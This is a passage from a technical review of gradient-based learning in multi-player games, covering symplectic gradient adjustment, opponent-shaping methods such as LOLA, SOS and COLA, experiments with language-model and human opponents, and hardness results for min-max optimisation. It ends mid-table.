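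The largest speedup came in a third test, which trained one small network to encode images of digits and another to encode their names. An epoch took 0.19 seconds with low-rank SGA and 207 seconds with exact SGA, and the two reached similar losses. But the exact version built the full matrices of mixed derivatives, which SGA does not need. Vater and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with the usual version, which needs only two extra backward passes. They also set the weight of the correction to at most 0.0001, so both methods may have behaved almost like plain gradient play, which they did not include in this test.

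Low-rank SGA saves computation but not memory, because $M$ is a full matrix. For networks with a million weights in total, $M$ would have $10^{12}$ entries.

*MultiLRSGA* (May 2026) extends the method to any number of players but doesn't solve the memory problem. Each player estimates how its own gradient depends on everyone's actions, and its correction adds up the effects of all the others. With $h$ players, the bound on the error in the correction is $h-1$ times the bound for each player's estimate, so the guarantee requires smaller steps as the number of players grows. The one experiment had three players who chose four numbers in total. Both the new method and plain play converged, but the new method converged faster and oscillated less. The game suits the method unusually well, because at the equilibrium $S$ is the identity matrix, and with the chosen weight of 1 the exact correction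 gives $(I-A)(I+A)=I-A^2$, which has no rotation left.

### Newton steps for matrix games

When two players randomise over lists of actions in a zero-sum game, their costs have the form $xy$. Each player's cost then has zero curvature in that player's own probabilities, so several of the rules above do not apply. The probabilities must also stay non-negative and sum to one. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses second-order information about these constraints instead.

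They look for a zero of

$$R(z)=\Pi(z)-(I+\gamma J)^{-1}\big(2\Pi(z)-z\big),$$

where $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest valid pair of probability lists and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The inverse is the step that competitive gradient descent would take in this game without the limits. If $R(z)=0$, then $\Pi(z)$ is a Nash equilibrium. The function $R$ is made of linear pieces, and which piece applies depends on which actions have positive probability. Newton's method solves a linear equation in one step, so progress is very fast once the method has found the right piece. The actual step solves $(G+\mu I)\Delta z=-R$, where $G$ is the slope of the current piece and the damping $\mu$ shrinks with $R$. Near a solution the error is roughly squared at every step.

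Newton steps can be unstable far from a solution. Yang and colleagues therefore start with *predictive regret matching plus*, a fast first-order method for such games, and switch to Newton steps once exploitability is low enough. The table gives the average time in seconds on ten random games in which one player has 400 actions and the other 800.

| Target exploitability | First-order method alone | With Newton steps |
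|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 6.42 | 4.29 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 21.97 | 4.31 |
| $10^{-12}$ | not reached | 4.32 |

The combined method was more than ten times slower than the first-order method at moderate accuracy, because it must invert a matrix at the start and solve a linear system at every Newton step. It was about five times faster at an accuracy of $10^{-10}$, and further digits took almost no extra time. The advantage also depends on the game, since the first-order method alone quickly reached high precision on Kuhn poker and a set of security games.

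## When every player anticipates the others' learning

In competitive gradient descent, each player accounts for the other's next move. A player can also consider how its own choice will change that move, as a Stackelberg leader does. If every player does this, no one is a follower who simply responds. *Opponent shaping* means choosing updates for their effect on how another player learns. Its outcomes can vary greatly depending on who else is doing it.

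### One step of foresight for everyone

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, gave every player an unrolled gradient with a single simulated step. Player 1 expects player 2 to take a plain gradient step of size $\eta$, and therefore minimises

$$f_1\Big(x,\;y-\eta\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}(x,y)\Big)\approx f_1-\eta\Big(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}.$$

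Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to $x$ gives three terms:

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}\;\underbrace{-\,\eta\,\frac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}}_{\text{lookahead}}\;\underbrace{-\,\eta\,C^\top\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}}_{\text{shaping}},\qquad C=\frac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y\,\partial x}.$$

The lookahead term adjusts the gradient of player 1's cost to account for player 2's next step, but takes that step as given. The shaping term accounts for player 1's influence on the step. Changing $x$ changes the gradient of player 2's cost, and therefore player 2's next step, so player 1 changes $x$ to steer that step toward a lower cost for player 1. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed.

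In a zero-sum game the two terms are equal, and each is the correction $f_{xy}f_y$ shared by the rules in the previous section. In other games the terms can differ. At a point where both players' own gradients are zero, the lookahead term vanishes, but the shaping term remains as long as player 1's objective depends on $y$ and player 1 can influence $y$. Shaping can therefore move the players away from a Nash equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues omitted the lookahead term to focus on shaping, but most later work keeps it.

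### Two firms that both anticipate

Suppose each firm in the duopoly believes its rival will change output by $s$ units for every extra unit the firm itself produces. Firm 1 then stops adjusting where $(2+s)q_1+q_2=1$. By symmetry, each firm produces $1/(3+s)$.

| What each firm expects of its rival | $s$ | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches every change | $+1$ | 0.250 | 0.125 |
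| It stays put (Nash) | $0$ | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| It responds as a follower would | $-\tfrac12$ | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| It responds as a firm in the row above would | $-\tfrac23$ | 0.429 | 0.061 |
| It offsets every change | $-1$ | 0.500 | 0 |

A single leader gains by assuming that its rival's best response has a slope of $-\tfrac12$. When both firms assume this, each raises its output because it expects the other to cut back. Neither cuts back, and both earn less than at the Nash equilibrium.

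LOLA without the lookahead term reaches this outcome at $\eta=\tfrac12$. With the term, the outcome at that step size is even worse, because one predicted step takes the rival to its best response. Each firm then picks the leader's quantity of $\tfrac12$, and the price falls to zero. At $\eta=0.1$ both versions stay near the Nash quantity of 0.333, at about 0.345 without the term and 0.346 with it.

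### Beliefs that match behaviour

The firms' beliefs in the third row are also wrong. A firm that expects slope $s$ produces $q_1=(1-q_2)/(2+s)$, so its own output responds with slope $-1/(2+s)$. If both firms expect $-\tfrac12$, both actually respond with $-\tfrac23$. If they correct their beliefs to $-\tfrac23$, their responses steepen to $-\tfrac34$, and so on. Belief and behaviour agree only when

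$$s=-\frac1{2+s},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s=-1.$$

Each firm then thinks its output has no effect on the price, so it keeps expanding while the price is above zero. Total output is 1, which can be split between the firms in any way, and profits are zero.

Economists call this kind of assumed response a *conjectural variation*, an idea that dates to Arthur Bowley's work in 1924. In a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, every player acts optimally given its conjecture, and the conjecture matches how the other player actually responds. Perry (1982), in *Oligopoly and Consistent Conjectural Variations*, found that with a fixed number of firms and constant marginal costs, the consistent outcome is the competitive one, as in this duopoly. With rising marginal costs, it lies between the competitive and Cournot outcomes. If output $q$ costs $\tfrac12q^2$, for example, the consistent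 slope is about $-0.38$ and each firm produces 0.276, compared with 0.25 under Cournot and 0.333 under competition.

The concept has several problems. A firm that chooses once, at the same time as its rival, cannot respond to it, so the conjecture must represent something outside the game, such as learning between rounds. Consistent conjectures may also be hard to find. Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, characterise them near an equilibrium by approximating the costs with quadratics. This gives coupled matrix equations, of which the duopoly's $s^2+2s+1=0$ is a scalar case. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that a duopoly with quadratic marginal costs may have no polynomial consistent conjectures. Klemperer and Meyer (1988), in *Consistent conjectures equilibria*, showed that every outcome satisfies one generalised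 definition of consistency, so that definition cannot be used to predict which outcome will occur.

### Why the repeated dilemma turns out differently

LOLA became known for a game in which mutual anticipation helps both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets $-1$ if both cooperate and $-2$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets $-3$. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

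Foerster and colleagues had the players repeat the game indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.96. Each player learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, plain gradient learners ended up defecting and averaged $-1.98$ per round. LOLA learners averaged $-1.06$. Their behaviour fitted *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, 81% of the time, compared with 21% for plain learners. The shaping term accounts for the difference, since *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* found that learners with only the lookahead term mostly defect.

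Tit-for-tat resembles the first row of the duopoly table, where each firm expects the other to match its changes and both restrict output to the monopoly level. A firm that chooses a single quantity cannot promise to match its rival. Best responses slope downwards, so a firm can make its rival cut output only by producing more itself. In the repeated dilemma, players choose policies, which can reward cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects averages $-1.92$, while one who cooperates averages $-1$. A player who makes its policy more reciprocal therefore gives the other an incentive to move towards cooperation in its next learning step, and then benefits from that step.

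The effect of shaping also depends on how many equilibria the game has. The duopoly has one Nash equilibrium, so shaping can only move the firms away from it. The repeated dilemma has infinitely many, including mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat, so shaping can determine which one the players reach.

### Estimating the shaping term from play

In the repeated dilemma, a program can compute each player's expected reward exactly. In larger games it has to estimate gradients from sampled play. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the players' policies, with parameters $x$ and $y$, and let $V_2$ be player 2's expected total reward. Foerster and colleagues estimate the cross-derivative that shaping needs from log-probabilities, much as Dai and colleagues do for robot design:

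$$\frac{\partial^2V_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_{2,t}\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_x\log\pi_1(a_l|s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_y\log\pi_2(b_l|s_l)\Big)^{\!\top}\right].$$

Here $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the two players' actions in situation $s_l$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{2,t}$ is player 2's reward at time $t$. Each reward counts towards all the earlier actions of both players. The estimate is correct on average because the players draw their actions independently, but it is noisy. Each update used a batch of 4,000 episodes. In the repeated dilemma, sampled LOLA averaged $-1.17$, slightly worse than the exact version.

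"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two players who take every coin they can reach therefore average zero points. Plain learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when each learner had to infer the other's parameters from its actions.

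A gradient step on a network's weights can change its behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the network represents its policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (POLA, 2022) therefore replaces the predicted gradient step with one that limits how much the opponent's behaviour changes. This made cooperation in the Coin Game more reliable.

### When the opponent is shaping too

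LOLA players assume that the other player is a plain gradient learner. When two of them meet, both are wrong. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* illustrates the harm with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. Their costs are

$$f_1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad f_2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

The riders want their efforts to balance, but each also prefers to pedal forwards. Under plain gradient play, they stop where $x+y=1$, with an average loss of zero. Under LOLA, each rider pushes harder to make the other yield. At a learning rate of 0.1, they stop where $x+y=\tfrac43$, with an average loss of $\tfrac49$.

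The proposed remedy, stable opponent shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1. Two rules set $p$ in every round:

1. Reduce $p$ if necessary, so that the full step never points against the step with lookahead alone.
2. When the players' own gradients have a combined length $\|v\|$ below a chosen threshold, keep $p$ at or below $\|v\|^2$.

Shaping therefore fades out near a stationary point of the game. For small enough steps, SOS can converge only to such points. It has the same local convergence guarantee as SGA. In the duopoly, it can converge only to the Nash quantities. In the repeated dilemma, players using SOS cooperated as well as those using LOLA, because mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium and shaping only has to steer the players there. The original rule uses one $p$ for all players. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*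 (2020) uses a version in which each player computes its own $p$, and the convergence guarantee still holds.

SOS still leaves each player with a wrong model of the other. A player could instead model its opponent as a LOLA learner, then as one that expects to face a LOLA learner, and so on, but *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence may not converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, each level roughly doubles the predicted step. *COLA* also corrects Schäfer and Anandkumar's claim that expanding competitive gradient descent as a series recovers these higher levels of LOLA. The series recovers only higher levels of lookahead, without shaping.

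Their alternative, consistent LOLA, looks directly for a pair of update rules $g_1$ and $g_2$ that predict each other correctly:

$$g_1=-\alpha\frac{\partial}{\partial x}f_1\big(x,\,y+g_2(x,y)\big),\qquad g_2=-\alpha\frac{\partial}{\partial y}f_2\big(x+g_1(x,y),\,y\big).$$

Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of each equation. This needs only second derivatives.

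Earlier work led by Letcher had suggested that LOLA drifts from equilibrium because it is inconsistent, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can drift too, and that a game can have several consistent pairs. In the duopoly with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, one consistent pair sends each firm straight to the Nash quantity, $\tfrac13$, from any starting point. Neither firm can influence a rival that behaves like this, so neither tries. With $\alpha=0.1$, however, the consistent pair of the same form settles at 0.343. Under consistent *learning*, each firm predicts that its rival will take a single step of fixed size, not the complete response assumed under consistent *conjectures*, which drive profits to zero.

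Consistency made learning more robust to large steps. On the zero-sum game $xy$, LOLA and SOS diverge whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 1, while every linear consistent pair converges at any $\alpha$. In an ultimatum game, one player offers to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the uneven offer and leave both with nothing. Only consistent LOLA reliably reached the even split when the predicted steps were large, and every method reached the uneven split when they were small. In the repeated dilemma, all the methods defected at a step size of 0.03. At a step size of 1, consistent LOLA came close to the best total payoff, although its networks satisfied the consistency equations less well than in the other games.

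### Training against a best responder

An opponent may also keep learning for much longer than one predicted step. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) found that such an opponent can exploit POLA. In its experiments, a search algorithm played the Coin Game against trained POLA agents, simulating many continuations before each move. The algorithm earned more by sometimes taking coins of the POLA agent's colour than it would have by cooperating fully.

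The method trains the agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best response to whatever policy it faces. The detective needs differentiable information about the agent's policy, so at each point in the game, the program simulates what would happen if the detective took each possible action and then played randomly against the agent. The detective uses the estimated rewards to choose its real action. It trains against current and past versions of the agent, with noise added to their weights.

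The agent then learns from a policy gradient with an extra term:

$$\mathbb E\Big[R_1\sum_t\big(\nabla_x\log\pi_1(a_t|s_t)+\nabla_x\log\pi_2(b_t|\pi_1,s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $R_1$ is the agent's total reward. The second term is the effect of the agent's policy on the detective's actions, so the agent is in effect a Stackelberg leader. After training, Aghajohari and colleagues discard the detective.

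| Coin Game opponent | Best Response Shaping agent's return | POLA agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself (full cooperation gives 0.34) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| One that always defects (never retaliating gives −0.31) | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The new agent cooperated almost fully with a copy of itself, and the search algorithm found no better response to it than cooperating. POLA retaliated more strongly against an opponent that always defected. The comparison used only three training runs of the new method and six of POLA.

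To produce this cooperation, the agent had to train against copies of itself as well as anticipate a best responder. The gradient for this self-play included the copy's actions. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in a symmetric game, this is equivalent to having the two players share their rewards. Without self-play, the agents learned to extort. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, they defected first and then copied the opponent, relying on a rational opponent to put up with the first defection. When two such agents play each other, both defect in every round.

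### Shaping between language models

LOLA's second derivatives are hard to estimate for a language model, and a real opponent's parameters are usually secret. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoid both problems by treating the opponent's whole learning process as part of the environment. Two copies of a model with about two billion parameters, gemma-2-2b-it, play a repeated game:

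1. They play 20 rounds, each answering with a single token, such as C or D.
2. The ordinary learner updates its weights to increase its reward in those rounds.
3. They repeat this until they have played five such episodes.
4. The shaper updates its weights to increase its total reward over all five.

The shaper can therefore learn that giving up reward in one episode leads to more reward after the opponent has updated. Neither player differentiates through the other. The shaper's prompt contains the last outcome and a count of all earlier outcomes across the five episodes, while the ordinary learner is given only the last outcome.

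The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were now 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. In matching pennies, the winner got 1 and the loser got $-1$. In chicken, players got 2 each if both swerved and $-5$ each if both went straight. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. In the stag hunt, players got 4 each if both hunted stag and 1 each if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got 0. The last game in the table is the prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation raised from 3 to 6.

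| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 and 2.86 |

The first two results are far from equilibrium. The opponent could have secured at least 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and an average of zero in matching pennies by choosing at random. The shaper exploited how its opponent learned, possibly because a policy that almost always cooperates rarely samples a defection, which leaves little evidence that defecting would score higher.

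Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the longer record in the prompt alone could explain the shaper's advantage. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but relabelling the opponent's actions reversed the result to 1.00 and 3.00. The better-informed player's initial advantage therefore came from the model's habits with particular letters. A shaper still averaged almost 3 against the relabelled opponent.

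The shaper also exploited opponents with different starting habits, getting at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma whether the opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered its reward to 3.50. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game but mostly left the opponents' settings at their defaults. They also tested only one small model, in two-action games without conversation between the players.

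### People against adaptive machines

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tests a learning machine against human opponents. Each participant moved a cursor to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor position $h$ and on a number $m$ that the machine chose and the participant could not see. The machine had its own cost, $\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$. Three experiments, with 20 people each, used different learning rules for the machine. The costs below follow from the paper's formulas.

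| Predicted outcome | $h,\ m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276, 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine followed its own gradient. When it held its Nash action fixed, people settled near the Nash equilibrium. As the machine learned faster, people moved towards the Stackelberg equilibrium in which they lead. At the fastest rate, the machine in effect played $m=h$, and people found the best cursor position given that reaction. Two gradient learners would have stayed at the Nash equilibrium whatever their learning rates.

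In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it by playing two rules that differed by a constant and comparing the resulting cursor positions. It then adopted the best rule given that estimate. Over ten repetitions, people's responses moved towards the consistent-conjectures prediction. The shift was statistically significant for the slopes of the responses but not for the actions. Better modelling left the machine worse off and the person better off, whereas in the duopoly consistent conjectures made both players worse off.

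In the third experiment, the machine shaped the person's choices. It played $m=Lh$, tried slightly different values of $L$, and kept moving $L$ in the direction that lowered its own cost. Under this rule, the slope of the person's cost at $h=0$ is $\tfrac{2}{15}-\tfrac{22}{75}L$. This slope is zero at $L=\tfrac5{11}$, so a person who minimises their own cost chooses $h=0$, the position that is best for the machine. The machine needed no knowledge of the person's cost function. The final values of $L$ differed significantly from the prediction, but the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the optimum.

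People responded almost optimally to the bar they saw, so the machine could steer them. But they could not see the machine's action, earned $2 however well they did, and played for less than 15 minutes. A person who knew that the machine was adapting might accept a short-term loss to influence it in return.

### Cooperation or exploitation

Foerster and colleagues argue that self-interest alone can lead learners to shape one another, and that both then benefit. In their repeated dilemma, switching from plain learning to LOLA raised a player's average from $-1.99$ to $-1.28$ against a plain learner, and from $-1.54$ to $-1.04$ against another LOLA learner. A plain learner's average also rose, from $-1.99$ to $-1.54$, when its opponent switched to LOLA. A player that anticipated LOLA gained nothing by it, averaging $-1.17$ against a LOLA learner. The language models' stag hunt also supports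 this argument, because the shaper led both players to the outcome that was best for each.

The case for exploitation depends on who can respond. The language model that lost almost everything in the prisoner's dilemma updated on one episode at a time, while the shaper planned over five. The people in the third experiment adapted under a rule that the machine could change. Foerster and colleagues expected that a stronger search could find ways to exploit LOLA, and a search has since exploited POLA, LOLA's successor. Even an opponent that responds perfectly can be exploited, since the agents trained without self-play learned to extort from one.

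Several of the cooperative results also depended on changing the players' objectives. Best Response Shaping added self-play that amounts to sharing rewards, and the language model that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma got a bonus for cooperating. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes this change explicit. It reports that LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent tend to reach the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each player gets a reward of 1 instead of 4. In its method, player 1 minimises $f_1+c_1f_2$ and adjusts the weight $c_1$ during play. If both weights were fixed at 1 in the duopoly, the firms would maximise their joint profit and cut total output to $\tfrac12$, which is better for them but worse for their customers.

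## What can be guaranteed, and what has been proved impossible

Most convergence theorems so far are local, meaning they apply only once play is close to a suitable point, but in some classes of games play converges from any starting point. For zero-sum games in general, proofs from 2026 show that no method can guarantee finding even a stationary point with a reasonable number of gradient evaluations.

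### Games where play converges from anywhere

Let $V(z)$ stack all the players' own gradients. If the game is strongly monotone, the condition introduced earlier for groups of followers, then very small gradient steps always bring the players closer to the equilibrium $z^*$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|z-z^*\|^2=-V(z)^\top(z-z^*)\le-\mu\|z-z^*\|^2.$$

The duopoly satisfies this condition with $\mu=1$, so the firms reach the Nash quantities wherever they start. If the condition holds only with $\mu=0$, the game is *monotone*. The distance to the equilibrium then cannot grow, but it may stay the same, as it does when players circle the origin of $xy$. Extragradient steps make it shrink.

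Every zero-sum game in which $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ is monotone. In 1965, J. B. Rosen showed that gradient play converges in many-player games with concave payoffs and a unique equilibrium if the players' learning rates have suitable ratios.

In a potential game, small gradient steps descend a single function, so they cannot cycle. If the actions are bounded, play approaches stationary points, but it may not approach a particular equilibrium. In the earlier game with costs $x^2+3xy$ and $y^2+3xy$, the potential is $x^2+3xy+y^2$, which has a saddle at the origin. If both actions must lie between $-1$ and $1$, play from almost any start approaches $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ instead, which, like the origin, are Nash equilibria.

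Convergence is also common when the players' actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that an increase by one player makes the others want to increase too. The players then tend to rise or fall together instead of chasing one another. *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2018) studies players who know nothing about the game and see only their own payoffs. Each player tries a small random increase or decrease, then moves in whichever direction raises its payoff, by an amount proportional to the gain. In games with strategic complements, this process almost surely finds a stable Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff has a single peak in its own action and players affect each other in the same direction. The exception is a special case in which the players split into two groups and each player interacts only with the other group.

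Non-convex costs are manageable when only one side has them. If a function has a range of 1 and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, a gradient step of size $1/L$ from a point where the slope is at least $\epsilon$ lowers the function by at least $\epsilon^2/(2L)$. There can therefore be at most $2L/\epsilon^2$ such steps. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables.

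If $f$ is concave in $y$ but not convex in $x$, a program can efficiently find the reply to any $x$ that is worst for player 1, so player 1 can descend $\phi(x)=\max_yf(x,y)$, after some smoothing if $\phi$ has kinks. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the number of gradient evaluations is polynomial in the number of variables and in $1/\epsilon$. The result may still be a poor stationary point, as in any non-convex minimisation. The same reasoning applies to a leader whose follower has a smooth, strongly convex cost, because the leader then minimises the single function $f_1(x,r(x))$.

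### A game with nowhere good to stop

In a general game, no function has to fall at every step, so the counting argument fails. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, shows that no cleverer update rule can repair this. Letcher calls a method reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and avoids strict maxima, where every player would gain by moving in any direction. One of the counterexamples is the zero-sum game

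$$f=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac14y^4.$$

Its only stationary point is the origin, which is a strict maximum. Under very small gradient steps, the players' distance $r$ from the origin follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12r^2=r^2-(x^4+y^4).$$

Since $x^4+y^4$ lies between $\tfrac12r^4$ and $r^4$, the distance $r$ grows while it is below 1 and shrinks while it is above $\sqrt2$. The players end up circling in the ring between these radii. Letcher proves that, with small enough steps and from almost every starting point, extragradient, consensus optimisation, SGA, competitive gradient descent, LOLA and SOS also stay bounded without converging.

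Methods that converge here end up at the wrong point. Consensus optimisation converges to the origin if its weight $\lambda$ exceeds $\tfrac12$. Descent on exploitability can also stop there, because exploitability has a local minimum of $\tfrac12$ at the origin.

In another of Letcher's games, both players' costs go to infinity in every direction, yet the only stationary point is again a strict maximum. A single cost function that goes to infinity in every direction always has a minimum. In this game, a reasonable method can only cycle or drive both costs to infinity, and all 1,000 simulated runs with small steps cycled. Letcher also shows that adding a genuine equilibrium may not help, because the region from which play reaches it can be so small that a random start almost always falls outside it.

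### Finding any stationary point at all

A less ambitious goal is to find any stationary point, good or bad. If the actions are bounded, one always exists. Let both players take a gradient step and, if the step takes a player outside its permitted set, move that player back to the nearest permitted point. This is a continuous map from the set of joint actions to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some point maps to itself. These fixed points are exactly the stationary points. A program needs only an approximate one, where

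$$\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}(x'-x)\ge-\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\Big)^{\!\top}(y'-y)\le\epsilon$$

for all permitted $x'$ and $y'$. Local Nash equilibria and local minimax points are stationary, so a method that always found one of those would solve this problem too.

Since a solution always exists and is easy to check, the problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which few researchers expect. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) explains the classes that theorists use for such problems. *PPAD* is defined by a puzzle about a network of $2^n$ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A program gives the neighbours of any node on request, and one node is known to start a line. The line must end somewhere, but the obvious method of finding an end, following the arrows,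 could take $10^{30}$ steps when $n=100$.

A problem belongs to PPAD if it translates efficiently into this puzzle. It is *PPAD-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly, and *PPAD-complete* if both are true. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game from its payoff tables is PPAD-complete. Most theorists believe that no fast algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

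*CLS* is a smaller class, in which every node also has a score that rises along the line. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a point in a bounded region where gradient descent stops is CLS-complete. However, this hardness appears only when the program must find many digits of the answer. At moderate accuracy, gradient descent is fast enough, by the counting argument above.

Another measure of difficulty is a *query bound*, the number of points at which a method must evaluate $f$ and its gradient in the worst case. The method can choose any points and do unlimited computation between queries. The bound doesn't rely on unproved assumptions, but it doesn't apply to methods that can inspect the formula for $f$.

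### Removing the linked constraints

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved both kinds of hardness for games where one player's action limits what the other may choose. Finding an approximate stationary point is then PPAD-complete and can take exponentially many queries. Later work showed that such proofs can use a cost of the form

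$$f=F(x)^\top(x-y),$$

with constraints that keep $x$ and $y$ close together. Player 2 then moves along $-F(x)$, and so does player 1, apart from a term proportional to $x-y$. They can stop only at the solution of a problem about $F$ that is already known to be hard.

This argument depends on the linked constraints. It works even when $f$ is linear in one player's action, a case that is tractable when the players' constraints are independent.

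*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves a partial hardness result without linked constraints, for symmetric games, where $f(x,y)=-f(y,x)$. If both players run the same algorithm from the same start, they make identical moves, so they can only reach stationary points with $x=y$. Finding such a point is PPAD-complete even for quadratic $f$, so these algorithms cannot always succeed in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

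*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves that the general problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint on each variable is that it lies between 0 and 1. Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria make one player imitate the other. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away.

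Bernasconi and Castiglioni use the distance between the players instead. Their game simulates a circuit of logic gates, where a wire carries a 1 if the matching parts of $x$ and $y$ are far apart and a 0 if they are close. If every gate works at a stationary point, that point solves a PPAD-hard problem about the circuit. If a gate fails, the corresponding parts of $x$ and $y$ must be close, and their common value then solves a second PPAD-hard problem encoded in the cost function.

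### Exponentially many queries

That proof gave no bound on the number of queries, because a method can inspect its circuit directly. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues added gates whose behaviour a method can discover only by querying them. They proved that any method needs at least $2^{d^c}$ queries in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$, where $d$ is the number of variables per player. This holds even if $\epsilon$ shrinks only as a power of $1/d$.

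The bound also covers methods that use second derivatives, or derivatives of any fixed order. The cost function in the proof is made of smooth pieces, so a program can compute all these derivatives at a point from a modest number of queries to the hidden gates. Methods that use them therefore still need exponentially many queries. The bound applies to implicit gradients, SGA, competitive gradient descent and follow-the-ridge, and to unrolled gradients if each simulated step counts as a query.

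### Quadratic costs and small teams

Two groups independently showed in June 2026 that the problem is hard even when the costs are quadratic. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness when $f$ has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three products. Each variable is limited to values from 0 to 1, and the difficulty lies in finding which variables are at 0, which are at 1 and which are in between, with about 3.5 billion combinations for twenty variables. Without the limits, setting all the gradients to zero would give a linear system, which is easy to solve.

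The query bound does not cover this case. The gradient and second derivatives at a single point determine a quadratic up to a constant, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for quadratics and applies it to games between teams. Teammates share a payoff but randomise separately. Multiplying their probabilities makes the team's cost non-convex, even though each member's own problem is linear. The table compares several problems at moderate accuracy, where running time is allowed to grow as a power of $1/\epsilon$, and at fine accuracy, where it is allowed to grow only with the number of digits of accuracy.

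| Problem | Moderate accuracy | Fine accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one, with payoff tables | polynomial time | polynomial time |
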